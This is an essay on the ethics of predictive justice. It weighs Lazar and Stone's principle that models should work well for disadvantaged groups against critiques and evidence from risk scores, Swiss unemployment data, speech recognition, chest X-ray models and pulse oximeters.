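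People who disagree about how to weigh freedom against safety can sometimes agree that an algorithm's predictions are more useful than those of judges, without agreeing on a threshold. Narayanan describes a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, which compared an algorithm with judges deciding whom to jail before trial. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

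Some uses may have no reasonable threshold. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. According to Narayanan, the answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, an auditor has no reasonable threshold at which to compare two models for pretrial detention. Lazar and Stone's test works only if the model has at least one defensible use, and whether it has one depends on the decisions it would be used to make.

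Someone also has to set the range. The handout notes that officials have no authority to make unreasonable decisions, but if engineers decide what counts as unreasonable, they gain some of the power that the democratic argument denies them. Asking officials to name a range in advance may not work well either. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can't say how they weigh one value against another until they compare particular policies. As a sensible compromise, engineers could show officials a table like the one above and ask which rows they rule out, and the officials could then publish their answer.

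### Can a belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers hold that people can wrong each other without acting. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton 2023) explains the idea of doxastic wronging ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"), which Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder define as wronging someone by what one believes about her. Suppose a prejudiced security guard believes that a shopper from a racial minority is likely to steal, but he says nothing and leaves her alone. On Basu and Schroeder's view, he has still wronged her.

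In the published abstract of *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone describe their theory as "related to" doxastic wrong. But a doxastic wrong concerns a belief about a particular person, while their principle compares how well a model works for different groups. A model that is 99% accurate for every group, and that nobody could improve, satisfies the principle, yet an honest woman who gets a high risk score because of her address might still have a complaint like the shopper's. Conversely, a poor model may be unjust under the principle even when its prediction about a particular member of a disadvantaged group is correct.

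David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that there are any doxastic wrongs. One can defend their view by looking for something other than the belief to blame in each case. We can criticise the guard for his prejudice, for his carelessness with evidence, or for being ready to follow the shopper around. If he had none of these faults and the evidence supported his belief, a duty not to hold it would be a duty to ignore evidence. A defender of Basu could reply that the shopper would resent the belief itself, and that an apology for it would make sense. The dispute is hard to settle because real cases of prejudice usually combine the belief with these other faults.

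It is harder still to see how a model could wrong someone in this way. Ma and Valton suggest that COMPAS may have wronged Brisha Borden, a defendant to whom it gave a risk score of 8, whether or not a judge ever acted on the score. They put "belief" in quotation marks when they apply it to the software. Even if COMPAS has beliefs in some sense, wronging someone seems to require being able to answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Eggert's view that machines have no moral duties and can't appreciate the moral side of what they do. If she is right, COMPAS can't have wronged Borden.

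Lazar and Stone don't need to claim that a prediction can be unjust apart from its use. The handout discusses agents who endorse a model, such as a state or a technology company. Endorsing a model is an action, so even Enoch and Spectre, who deny that a belief can in itself wrong someone, could accept that it is sometimes wrong. Predictive justice can therefore be defended even if there are no doxastic wrongs.

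A company that sells a risk tool can do wrong by endorsing poor predictions, even if the judge who jails a defendant ignores them. An opponent might reply that endorsing a model is itself a decision, so all injustice still lies in decisions. But the company's decision is different from the judge's, and this is enough for Lazar and Stone to distinguish their norms from those that apply to the judge.

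It is less clear that the company could do wrong if nobody could ever use the predictions. If the makers of the skin cancer model deleted it before anyone else saw it, it is hard to say whom they would have treated unjustly. The handout says that an idealised example of Brian Hedden's contains no predictive injustice partly because nothing is at stake. This suggests that something must depend on a prediction for it to be unjust, even though it need not cause a bad decision. Similarly, an engineer who approves a bridge made of weak steel does wrong even if the bridge never falls, but only because people are going to cross it.

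### Prison or help

The clearest challenge to Lazar and Stone is that the same scores can seem unfair in one use but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a risk tool that wrongly flags Black prisoners more often than white ones. This seems unfair if a flag keeps people in prison, but not if it gets them useful services.

In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so Black defendants have the stronger complaint if a flag means jail. But suppose a county offers drug treatment or job training to everyone the tool flags. The most serious mistake is then to miss someone who will reoffend, and the tool missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. White defendants would then have the stronger complaint, even though the scores are the same.

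This example refutes the claim that a gap in false positive rates is unjust however people use the scores. Lazar and Stone don't need that claim, because their principle concerns whether a model could work better for disadvantaged groups. If the developers gave the tool better information about Black defendants, it could produce fewer false positives and false negatives. Judges would jail fewer people needlessly, and the county would overlook fewer people who need help. Black defendants could therefore complain about the missing information in either setting.

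That reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose the old tool wrongly flags 200 Black defendants for free job training, which they would all enjoy but don't need to stay out of trouble. A better tool would flag only 50 of them. Under the principle this is an improvement, but 150 members of a disadvantaged group lose something valuable. Lazar and Stone could reply that a county shouldn't rely on the tool's mistakes to train more people. It can lower the threshold or offer the course to everyone, and making that decision openly would let voters see what they are paying for.

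Loi and colleagues propose a test that depends partly on use. Evidence passes if it would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Camera footage of a robbery would pass, but a neighbourhood's past crime rate might fail if crime is concentrated there because of segregation and poverty. If evidence fails, they advise more caution about using it to punish people, such as by sending more patrols. But they think the failure is an additional reason to use the evidence supportively, such as by installing better street lighting. They apply the same reasoning to medicine. If unstable housing predicts that a drug won't work because patients miss appointments, a hospital should offer transport or other support instead of refusing the drug.

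Loi and colleagues object that Lazar and Stone's principle can't explain why predictive policing seems worse than a camera system when both operate in the same unjust society. This is a fair criticism of the principle as a complete theory, but the principle states only a necessary condition, so two systems can both satisfy it and still differ morally. Loi and colleagues' own test also has a stage that resembles Lazar and Stone's approach, in which an analyst can find out whether evidence depends on injustice before anyone decides how to use it. The use then determines what follows from her finding.

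### Modellers and decision-makers

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that a prediction can't be fair or unfair in itself, because fairness concerns consequences for people's lives and a prediction has none until someone uses it. They think only a decision system, which combines a prediction model with a rule for using it, can be fair or unfair. On their view, COMPAS by itself doesn't discriminate, but judges who rely on its scores may.

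They use bank loans to show how much the rule can vary. Suppose a bank earns α if a customer repays, loses β if she doesn't, and could earn γ by using the money elsewhere. If p is the probability that she repays, the loan is worth making when pα − (1 − p)β > γ, or

p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

If α is $1,000, β is $4,000 and γ is zero, the bank should lend to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.8. If a higher interest rate raises α to $2,000, the threshold falls to about 0.67. The predictions are the same, but the bank now accepts more people, and a system that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at the other.

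Scantamburlo and colleagues add that people can judge a prediction by its accuracy, because the customer eventually repays or doesn't, but judge a decision to lend by its purpose and consequences, because it has no outcome that would make it accurate or inaccurate. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, also attach unfairness to the decision rule. Among the people the rule affects, they compare those who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes.

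On this approach, the decision-maker says what to predict and which groups matter, chooses a measure of fairness, and decides how much profit or efficiency to give up for it. The modeller supplies the model and reports its performance. If the decision-maker wants to take fairness into account, the modeller must also supply, for each group, a way to turn scores into true probabilities and the distribution of those probabilities. Scantamburlo and colleagues think modellers usually lack the knowledge of the context and the competence to settle the moral questions themselves. A modeller can build fairness into the model, but she then needs to know the decision rule in advance, and the decision-maker is less free to change it later.

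This division of labour is close to Lazar and Stone's in practice. In both, people with the authority to make the final decision do so, and modellers must do more than hand over a score. Scantamburlo and colleagues say that if the decision rule isn't fixed, the modeller must build a model that works over the full range of probabilities. Lazar and Stone would similarly test a model over a range of thresholds, but they would leave out thresholds that nobody could justify.

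The disagreement matters most when a modeller delivers a poor model that the decision-maker can't repair. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in a disadvantaged group have the feature, and the model gives all 1,000 a score of 0.3. The scores are calibrated, but they don't separate the people who have the feature from those who don't. If a judge sets the threshold below 0.3, he wrongly flags 700 people, and if he sets it above 0.3, he misses 300. If the modeller could easily have used better data, the fault is hers and existed before the judge chose a threshold.

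Scantamburlo and colleagues can accept all this and say that she failed in her professional duty, which led to an unfair system. Lazar and Stone would call her failure an injustice. The two views differ in substance when the decision system turns out to be fair anyway. If the judge notices the problem, ignores the scores and interviews everyone himself, Scantamburlo and colleagues have no unfair system to criticise. Lazar and Stone could still criticise the company for endorsing a model that neglected the group, which seems right if it sold the same model to other courts.

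### The Swiss unemployment study

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin 2024) asks researchers to consider how a model will affect inequality once it is in use. Its example is public employment offices that predict who will be unemployed long-term. Some officials, called doves, give training to those at the highest risk, while hawks withhold it from the same people because they consider them hopeless cases. Being wrongly rated as high risk helps a person under the first policy and hurts them under the second, so Zezulka and Genin think it would be surprising if anyone could judge the predictions without knowing the policy.

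They tested this with Swiss records from 2003. After restricting the data to German-speaking cantons and making other exclusions, they had 64,296 unemployed people aged 24 to 55. They used half to train their models and the other half for a simulation. In the simulation half, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, defined as 12 months without work after the start of a training programme (or after an estimated start date for people who weren't in a programme).

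The simulation had four stages. Zezulka and Genin first estimated how much each of six programmes would help each person. The most effective ones, such as vocational training, reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search programmes slightly increased it. They then produced three sets of risk scores. The first had no fairness constraint, and the second aimed at statistical parity, which requires similar scores for women and men overall. The third aimed at equal opportunity, which requires the model to identify the same proportion of the women who become long-term unemployed as of the men who do.

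At the third stage, they ranked people for help. A rule modelled on practice in Flanders put those at the highest risk first. An Austrian-style rule gave priority to people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk. Finally, they filled the available places in order of priority, either at random or by giving each person the most effective programme that still had room. They also tried up to five times as many places.

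These are some of the results when each person got the most effective available programme:

| Scores and priority rule | Places | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | Existing | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| No constraint, highest risk first | Existing | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal opportunity, highest risk first | Existing | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| No constraint, highest risk first | Fivefold | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
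| Equal opportunity, highest risk first | Fivefold | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |
| No constraint, middle risk first | Fivefold | 35.3% | 34.1% | 1.2 |

The supposedly fair scores left a larger gap between women and men than the unconstrained scores did. With the existing number of places, the equal opportunity scores made the gap slightly larger than it had been in reality. This happened because women were at higher risk, but the constraints made their scores more like men's. Women then got about as many places in good programmes as men did, whereas the unconstrained scores would have given them more.

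Lazar and Stone can accept these results because their principle doesn't require equal scores or equal rates. The study also gives them some support. The unconstrained scores were roughly calibrated for both sexes, while the constrained scores tended to underestimate women's risk. If performance includes calibration, the constraints made predictions worse for the disadvantaged group. Overall accuracy shows this less clearly, since it was about 64 to 65% for all three sets of scores. The choice of scores also affected the gap more than the choice between the two priority rules. With five times as many places, adding the equal opportunity constraint widened the gap by 2.1 points, while switching to the Austrian-style rule widened it by 0.3.

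The offices did best when they predicted something other than risk, which is a bigger problem for Lazar and Stone. Compared with random assignment, matching people to the programmes that would help them most reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points with the existing places and 3.7 with five times as many. Zezulka and Genin suspect that risk scores are an unnecessary step. An office could make its risk scores as accurate as possible for women and still fail to ask which programme to offer them, which is the more useful question. The principle helps in choosing between models that predict the same thing, but not in deciding what to predict.

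The results come from a simulation, so they show what would probably happen only if its assumptions hold. Zezulka and Genin assumed that a course stays equally effective when many more people take it, which is doubtful if graduates compete for the same jobs. This assumption matters most for the fivefold results. They also assumed that the records included everything that influenced both which programme people got and whether they found work. But even if the exact figures are wrong, the reason the constraints backfired is simple and would apply wherever officials use scores to give extra help to people at higher risk.

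#### When predictions change what happens

Using a prediction can also affect whether it comes true. Suppose an employment office gives each of 100 people a score of 0.7 for the risk of remaining unemployed. If it offers them no help, 70 remain unemployed and the score looks perfect. If it trains them and only 55 remain unemployed, the same score looks 15 points too high, although it served the office's purpose. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* argues that such effects make "accurate prediction" ambiguous. In its unemployment example, a high-risk prediction can be self-fulfilling, while in its pneumonia example, a low-risk prediction can defeat itself by misleading doctors who decide which patients need care most urgently.

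This is a serious problem for a theory that assesses performance independently of decisions. Lazar and Stone could reply that a good prediction should specify its conditions. The office could predict a person's chance of remaining unemployed if she gets no help and her chance if she takes a computer course. The meaning of each prediction then wouldn't depend on which option the office chooses. But researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, so checking these predictions requires assumptions like those in the Swiss study. The modeller also has to know which options the office is considering, though not which one it will choose.

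### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan's criticism goes further than either of these proposals. He thinks the question of whether an algorithm is fair can be about only its statistical properties, which have little connection with what happens to people, or about the whole system of officials, rules and software, whose fairness nobody can judge by studying the algorithm. He therefore calls asking whether the algorithm itself is fair "effectively a category error".

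The effects of risk scores can depend heavily on the people who use them. Narayanan cites Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where the introduction of risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black ones, but not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient when they set bail, while those in racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. No one could have predicted the disparity from the scores alone.

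Better predictions wouldn't have removed it either, nor would they remove some of the other injustices that concern Narayanan. He describes governments that used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on the basis of flawed data, and gave them no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal forced the prime minister and his cabinet to resign. Making such a system equally accurate for every ethnic group would still leave the accused with no chance to appeal.

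Lazar and Stone concede much of this. They write in the handout that "predictive justice is not the most important thing," and they accept that outcomes and procedures matter more. So it could be right to use a predictively unjust model if it would lead to much better lives for disadvantaged people than any alternative. Their principle would still imply that something is wrong with the model, but that wouldn't settle whether officials should use it.

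Lazar and Stone can still resist the charge of a category error. A brick can't be a comfortable house, but it can be a bad brick, and a builder who supplies cracked bricks only for houses in poor neighbourhoods acts unjustly. The Kentucky research shows that scores don't determine outcomes by themselves, but not that judges would have done equally well with worse scores for Black defendants. Lazar and Stone also say that predictive justice is the particular responsibility of those who design and deploy models, who often have no control over bail rules or appeals.

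Narayanan would probably reply that this gives engineers the wrong priorities. He calls work on fair algorithms "a bandage for a bandage" when the algorithm itself distracts from a broken institution. A company could use Lazar and Stone's principle for publicity, as makers of hiring software already do with bias audits.

It is uncertain whether smaller improvements delay larger reforms, and Narayanan admits that this is hard to test. He also gives examples of companies and police forces that changed or abandoned a system because of concerns about bias. Amazon, for instance, dropped a CV-screening tool that was biased against women, and it could do so without first fixing the whole labour market. But he thinks that such cases are rare, and that most questions about how much inequality to tolerate belong to democratic politics. In 2016, for example, Amazon's free same-day delivery areas covered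 white residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency. It could not have learned from more accurate predictions of delivery costs how much of the legacy of segregation it had a duty to correct.

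## Why disadvantaged groups have a special claim to accurate prediction

Even if predictions need a moral standard of their own, that standard could treat every group alike. Lazar and Stone's principle instead asks developers to give some groups priority, and Lazar sketches the reason in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. His argument seems to have five steps:

1. Societies build their means of representing the world around advantaged people, whom they treat as normal.
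2. These means therefore work worse for disadvantaged people.
3. This helps to sustain the injustice that disadvantaged people suffer.
4. There is reason to remedy past injustice, and reason not to take part in sustaining it.
5. So people who build predictive models should give priority to how well the models work for disadvantaged groups.

Step 1 covers more than software, and Lazar's examples range "from sensors to the census". Suppose the officials who design a census assume a normal household is a couple and their children at one address. Their form then misses many poor people who move between relatives' homes, and the government sends too little money to the neighbourhoods where they stay. Nobody meant to hurt them, but they are now poorer, and the next census will probably miss them too.

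This is a small case of structural injustice. Loi and colleagues take their definition of the term from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. She says structural injustice exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups of people with domination or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities.

The first three steps are claims about how the world works. Lazar concludes that developers have this reason to give disadvantaged groups priority only if those claims are true.

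### Remedy and non-participation

Lazar gives two reasons to act. The backward-looking reason is that better predictions help make up for past injustice. The forward-looking reason is that developers should not contribute to, or participate in, the "cultural schemas" that sustain injustice today. A cultural schema is a shared habit of thought, such as assuming that one accent is simply how English sounds.

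Participating in a schema differs from contributing to it, because a participant may not make the schema any stronger. If a small company releases the fiftieth speech recogniser that misunderstands Black Americans, the schema may be as strong as before, but the company has still acted as if their speech didn't count. Someone who cares only about effects will see nothing wrong with the fiftieth product, so the appeal to participation depends on the more controversial idea that joining in an unjust practice can be wrong even when it makes no difference.

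In most real cases both grounds apply, but one can apply without the other. Suppose a government once banned a minority's script and burned most of what people had written in it. The minority is still poorer than other groups, but schools now teach the script and nobody looks down on it. Software for transcribing old family letters works badly on the script because few examples survive. The software's mistakes do almost nothing to keep the minority poor, but better software would restore a little of what the government destroyed, so only the remedial ground applies.

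Suppose refugees arrive in a country that has never wronged them. Nobody there has recordings of their accent, so the benefits office's telephone system fails to recognise their speech correctly. Landlords and employers have begun to treat them as slow or dishonest, and failed calls to the benefits office make it harder for them to prove otherwise. Even though the country has no past injustice towards them to remedy, the office has a strong reason not to help create a lasting injustice.

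### Speech recognition

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that this rate was roughly twice as high for speakers of African American English as for white speakers across five commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft (summarized in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, 2026).

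Many researchers explain such gaps along the lines of step 1. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the field, attributes them to design decisions that favour Standard American English as the norm. But a gap doesn't prove this explanation, and newer systems might have closed it.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream US English, with the accent that had the highest error rate. Averaged over all the systems, the error-rate gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases, to about its average for the whole period.

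These figures need some caution. If researchers compare a standard accent with the one that had the worst result out of 21 others, they will find some gap by chance, though a gap of 26 points would be very unlikely. Many of the speakers had also learned English as a second language, so human listeners might find some of them harder to understand too.

Better evidence for step 1 comes from cases where a system did worse than an earlier one. In one set of short sentences, these setbacks averaged 14.1 percentage points for speakers whose first language was Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for speakers of mainstream US English. The largest setback for the Nkore speakers was 65 points. In six of the eight sets, setbacks were significantly larger for the minority accent.

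Metzger and colleagues have a plausible explanation. They counted 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports and found that all of them included mainstream US English, but only 12 considered different accents. A developer will therefore notice before release if her new system gets worse at mainstream US English, but she probably won't notice if it gets worse at Nkore-accented English. She has treated one group's speech as normal without any hostility towards the other group.

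However, standard southern British English, a high-status accent, had the second-largest setbacks of six accents from the British Isles. This suggests that an accent's place in developers' tests matters more than its speakers' wealth or prestige. Step 1 is true to the extent that an accent's place in those tests correlates with its speakers' wealth or prestige.

Larger systems may not solve the problem either. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. They looked at two regular features of the dialect. Some speakers leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and some drop the last consonant of a word such as "test".

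The missing verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while the missing consonant mainly caused errors in the word it was missing from. When both occurred together, their effects added up but did not seem to make each other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The study had no white speakers for comparison, so it can't show how large the racial gap is now. But it does suggest that waiting for bigger models may not remove the cause of the gap.

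Balanced training data does not always remove gaps in accuracy either. Mojarad and Tang cite research on Irish in which a system trained on equal amounts of each dialect still recognised some dialects better than others. So even if developers stopped treating one group's speech as normal, some gaps would probably remain.

### Medical imaging

Medical imaging gives Lazar and Stone weaker support. Early work by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or covered by Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes. More recent research suggests that the gap may result less from what the models can detect than from where developers set the threshold for reporting disease.

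A model might give sick patients a score of 0.7 and healthy patients 0.4 in one group, but 0.5 and 0.2 in another. It would separate sick from healthy patients perfectly within each group. But a threshold of 0.35 would flag every healthy patient in the first group, and a threshold of 0.6 would miss every sick patient in the second. Separate thresholds for the two groups would remove these errors without changing the model.

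Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this pattern in 133 models and 702,206 images. They used AUROC to measure how well a model ranks patients. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Of the 133 models, 117 read chest X-rays. Two hospitals had recorded their patients' race, and within each, Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial difference in ranking for any of the 117 models. But false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the models in one hospital and 54 in the other. The typical difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays in the first hospital and six in the second.

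The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases. That makes it hard to say which group the model works worse for, because that depends on whether a false alarm or a missed case does more harm.

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the tests with 299 more models and used racially balanced images in the first stage of training for some of them. The result was the same, so a shortage of images of some groups at that stage can't be the main explanation. This counts against the view that every performance gap follows from step 1.

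The study doesn't prove that the models rank every group equally well. One of the hospitals had only 515 Black patients in its test data, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Also, if doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate for that group. Lotfinia and colleagues mention earlier warnings that the labels recording who is sick may differ in quality between groups, and comparing models against the same labels can't rule this out.

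### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and infers how much oxygen the blood is carrying, so its reading is a prediction in Lazar's broad sense. A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that among patients whose oximeters read 92 to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients actually had oxygen levels below 88% (figures from *The Silent Saboteur*, a guide for teaching doctors).

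Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models of the device that England's National Health Service had given people to use at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood samples, and measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on race. A reading above 94% counts as a miss here if the patient's true oxygen level was 92% or lower.

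| Measure | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading at the same true level | Baseline | 0.6 to 1.5 points higher |
| Low oxygen missed, across the five models | 1.2% to 26.9% | 7.6% to 62.2% |
| False alarms | More | Fewer |
| Ability to tell low oxygen from normal, over all thresholds | Better | Tended to be worse |
| Overall measurement error | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

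The last row seems to conflict with the others because all five oximeter models tended to read too low when oxygen was high and too high when it was low. Suppose an oximeter reads 96% for a light-skinned patient whose true level is 98%, and 92% for another whose true level is 90%. If both patients had darker skin, and this raised their readings by one point, the first error would shrink from two points to one and the second would grow from two to three. The average error would still be two points, but the larger error would be for the patient whose oxygen is dangerously low.

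This matters because the international standard for oximeters relies on a single measure of overall error. Martin and colleagues say the standard requires tests on only ten people and has no requirement about skin tone, while Pologe and colleagues say at least two of the ten must have dark skin. Either way, a manufacturer can meet the standard without finding out how often its oximeter misses low oxygen in dark-skinned patients.

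American manufacturers have rarely reported on the issue either. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries they submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Only 25% of those submitted since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before 2013, when the FDA first recommended testing on a range of skin tones. Some companies may have run such tests without mentioning them in their summaries, but the low figures fit step 1 well.

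#### A study that found no gap

Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three oximeters on 100 patients in Brazil and found no evidence that skin tone affected the errors. Readings were less accurate for older patients and those with lower oxygen levels.

The Brazilian study was too small to settle the question, with only ten patients in the darkest skin category. For two of the devices, the estimated difference between very dark and very light skin was about two percentage points, which is larger than the differences in the English study. But the margin of error was so wide that the true difference could have been nearly five points or zero. The Brazilian result is therefore compatible with the English one and gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

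#### A gap that engineers may have closed

Researchers have known since at least 1987 that pigment can distort oximeter readings, and an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, confirms that the pigment itself has this effect. Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, explain how it happens:

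1. Ordinary oximeters use small lamps (LEDs) whose red light covers a range of wavelengths.
2. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, so the light that gets through is slightly redder on average.
3. Blood without oxygen absorbs less of this redder light.
4. The oximeter therefore infers that the blood has more oxygen than it does. The mistake grows as oxygen falls, because there is then more blood of this kind.

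A laser produces light of almost exactly one wavelength, so melanin can dim it but can't change its colour. Pologe and colleagues tested laser oximeters on nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin, while lowering their blood oxygen in a laboratory. The variance of the errors was 3.54 for the laser devices and about 5.5 for two ordinary ones, and differences between dark and light skin accounted for most of the ordinary devices' extra variance. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, also conclude from a mathematical model that single-wavelength light could greatly reduce this bias.

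Eighteen healthy volunteers are too few to establish that lasers remove the gap in hospitals, and some of the researchers work for the company developing the device. But a remedy may not need lasers. The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet stricter criteria without significant changes. If the agency is right, hospitals could serve dark-skinned patients better just by choosing different products.

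Progress on the rules has been slow. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a non-binding draft. According to Martin and colleagues, it recommends tests on at least 150 people but would accept a difference of 1.5 points between dark and light skin, as large as the differences behind the missed cases in England. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made finishing the guidance only a second-tier priority for the coming year.

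So the evidence supports step 2 strongly for oximeters and fairly well for speech recognition. X-ray models make different errors for different groups, but the evidence doesn't clearly show that they perform worse for disadvantaged ones.

### Does worse performance help to sustain injustice?

Step 3 is harder to test because it concerns what happens to whole groups over years, but some of the effects are easy to trace. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of sleep apnoea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing properly in their sleep. Clinics often judge its severity partly by drops in the oximeter reading. Scoring by these drops detected roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black patients than in white patients. A Black patient's illness may therefore seem milder than it is, and a doctor who trusts the score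 may not offer her treatment.

The effects of poor speech recognition are partly psychological. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans said that recognition errors made them feel the technology wasn't made for them, and that they changed the way they spoke so that it would recognize their words. This illustrates a cultural schema well, because an assumption about whose speech is normal burdens these speakers.

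Narayanan's doubts about how much an algorithm's statistical properties matter to people's lives apply here too. The best reply is that these properties affect people much more directly with some tools than with others. After a bail score is calculated, judges and officials make many decisions that shape the defendant's later life, but a hospital may send a patient home that afternoon if an oximeter reads too high.

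Even so, none of this evidence shows how much longer an unjust society lasts because of its measuring tools. Poor health and failed phone calls make disadvantaged people's lives harder, which probably makes their disadvantage harder to escape. This supports the claim that poor performance *helps* to sustain injustice, but not that it is one of the main causes.

### When it helps to be hard to recognise

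Less accurate software is sometimes better for the people it is used on. Suppose 100 members of a persecuted minority take part in a protest, and the government wants to identify them from photographs and jail them all. Its software recognises 60 of them, and a more accurate version would recognise 95. If that version is easily available, the principle as worded counts the current software as unjust to the minority, even though replacing it would send 35 more of them to jail.

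This worry has changed research on facial recognition. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, describes a shift from measuring the technology's accuracy to asking whether anyone should use it. Critics point out that it exposes poor and marginalised people to constant surveillance and threatens their rights, however accurate it is.

One reply is that inaccurate software is dangerous too, because it can lead the police to someone who was at home during the protest. False matches on Britain's police database can similarly turn innocent people into suspects, and Birhane mentions Robert Williams, a Black man whom American police wrongly arrested because of a false match. But this reply doesn't cover the case where the government's software fails to recognise many people but almost never confuses them with others. In that case, the minority is still better off with the less accurate version.

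A stronger reply appeals to the reasons behind the principle. Developers should avoid helping to sustain injustice, and improving the protest software would help sustain it. Jailing more members of the minority wouldn't remedy anything either. Since neither of Lazar's grounds supports the improvement, the amended principle can treat the harm to the minority as a disproportionate cost. The original wording mentions only performance, so it gives the wrong answer here unless its defenders add this limit. They can also say that the government should not use either version of the software.

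Tools with several uses are a harder case. Suppose a hospital uses a speech recogniser to write notes, and a prison uses the same one to search inmates' recorded calls for suspicious words. If it works badly for speakers of African American English, patients who speak it get faulty notes, but inmates who speak it gain a little privacy. The developer can't improve the tool for the patients alone, but she can refuse to sell it to the prison. That would protect inmates better than a bad product does, since they would lose the privacy it gives them as soon as a competitor sold the prison something better.

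### Does a private developer owe a remedy?

People normally think that whoever commits an injustice should put it right. A company founded last year by recent immigrants had no part in slavery or segregation. Its founders can reasonably ask why it should pay for better recognition of African American English when the government bears far more responsibility.

One possible but not very convincing answer is that the company benefits from past injustice, since it trains its product on recordings that already cover advantaged speakers well. The company gains from having those recordings, but not from the lack of recordings of other speakers. If earlier researchers had recorded everyone, it would have a better product and more customers.

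The forward-looking ground gives a better answer, because it doesn't depend on who was at fault. The philosopher Deborah Hellman calls a related idea compounding injustice. As Loi and colleagues explain, someone who relies on evidence that reflects an earlier injustice can make that injustice worse. For example, an insurer that charges people more because they live beside a toxic dump adds to the harm, even if it didn't help put the dump there.

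Hellman's concern differs from Lazar and Stone's because her objection would apply even if the insurer's predictions were perfectly accurate. Loi and colleagues think this makes her account too broad to explain some moral differences, because it counts equally against predictive policing and a camera that records actual crimes. But her idea supports a narrower point that Lazar and Stone need, which is that people can have a duty not to add to an injustice they did not cause.

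The company could still object that its product makes nobody worse off. Suppose it offers a free app that captions phone calls, getting 90% of words right for advantaged speakers and 75% for disadvantaged ones. Neither group had captions before. It seems odd that the company acts unjustly by releasing an app that helps everyone, when it would have done nothing wrong by releasing no app.

A doctor has no duty to run a free clinic on her day off. But if she runs one and turns away patients from a poor neighbourhood whom she could treat with no extra effort, she acts wrongly. She can't defend herself by saying those patients would have had no clinic anyway. Similarly, a company may be free not to build a product and still have a duty not to neglect some users if it builds one.

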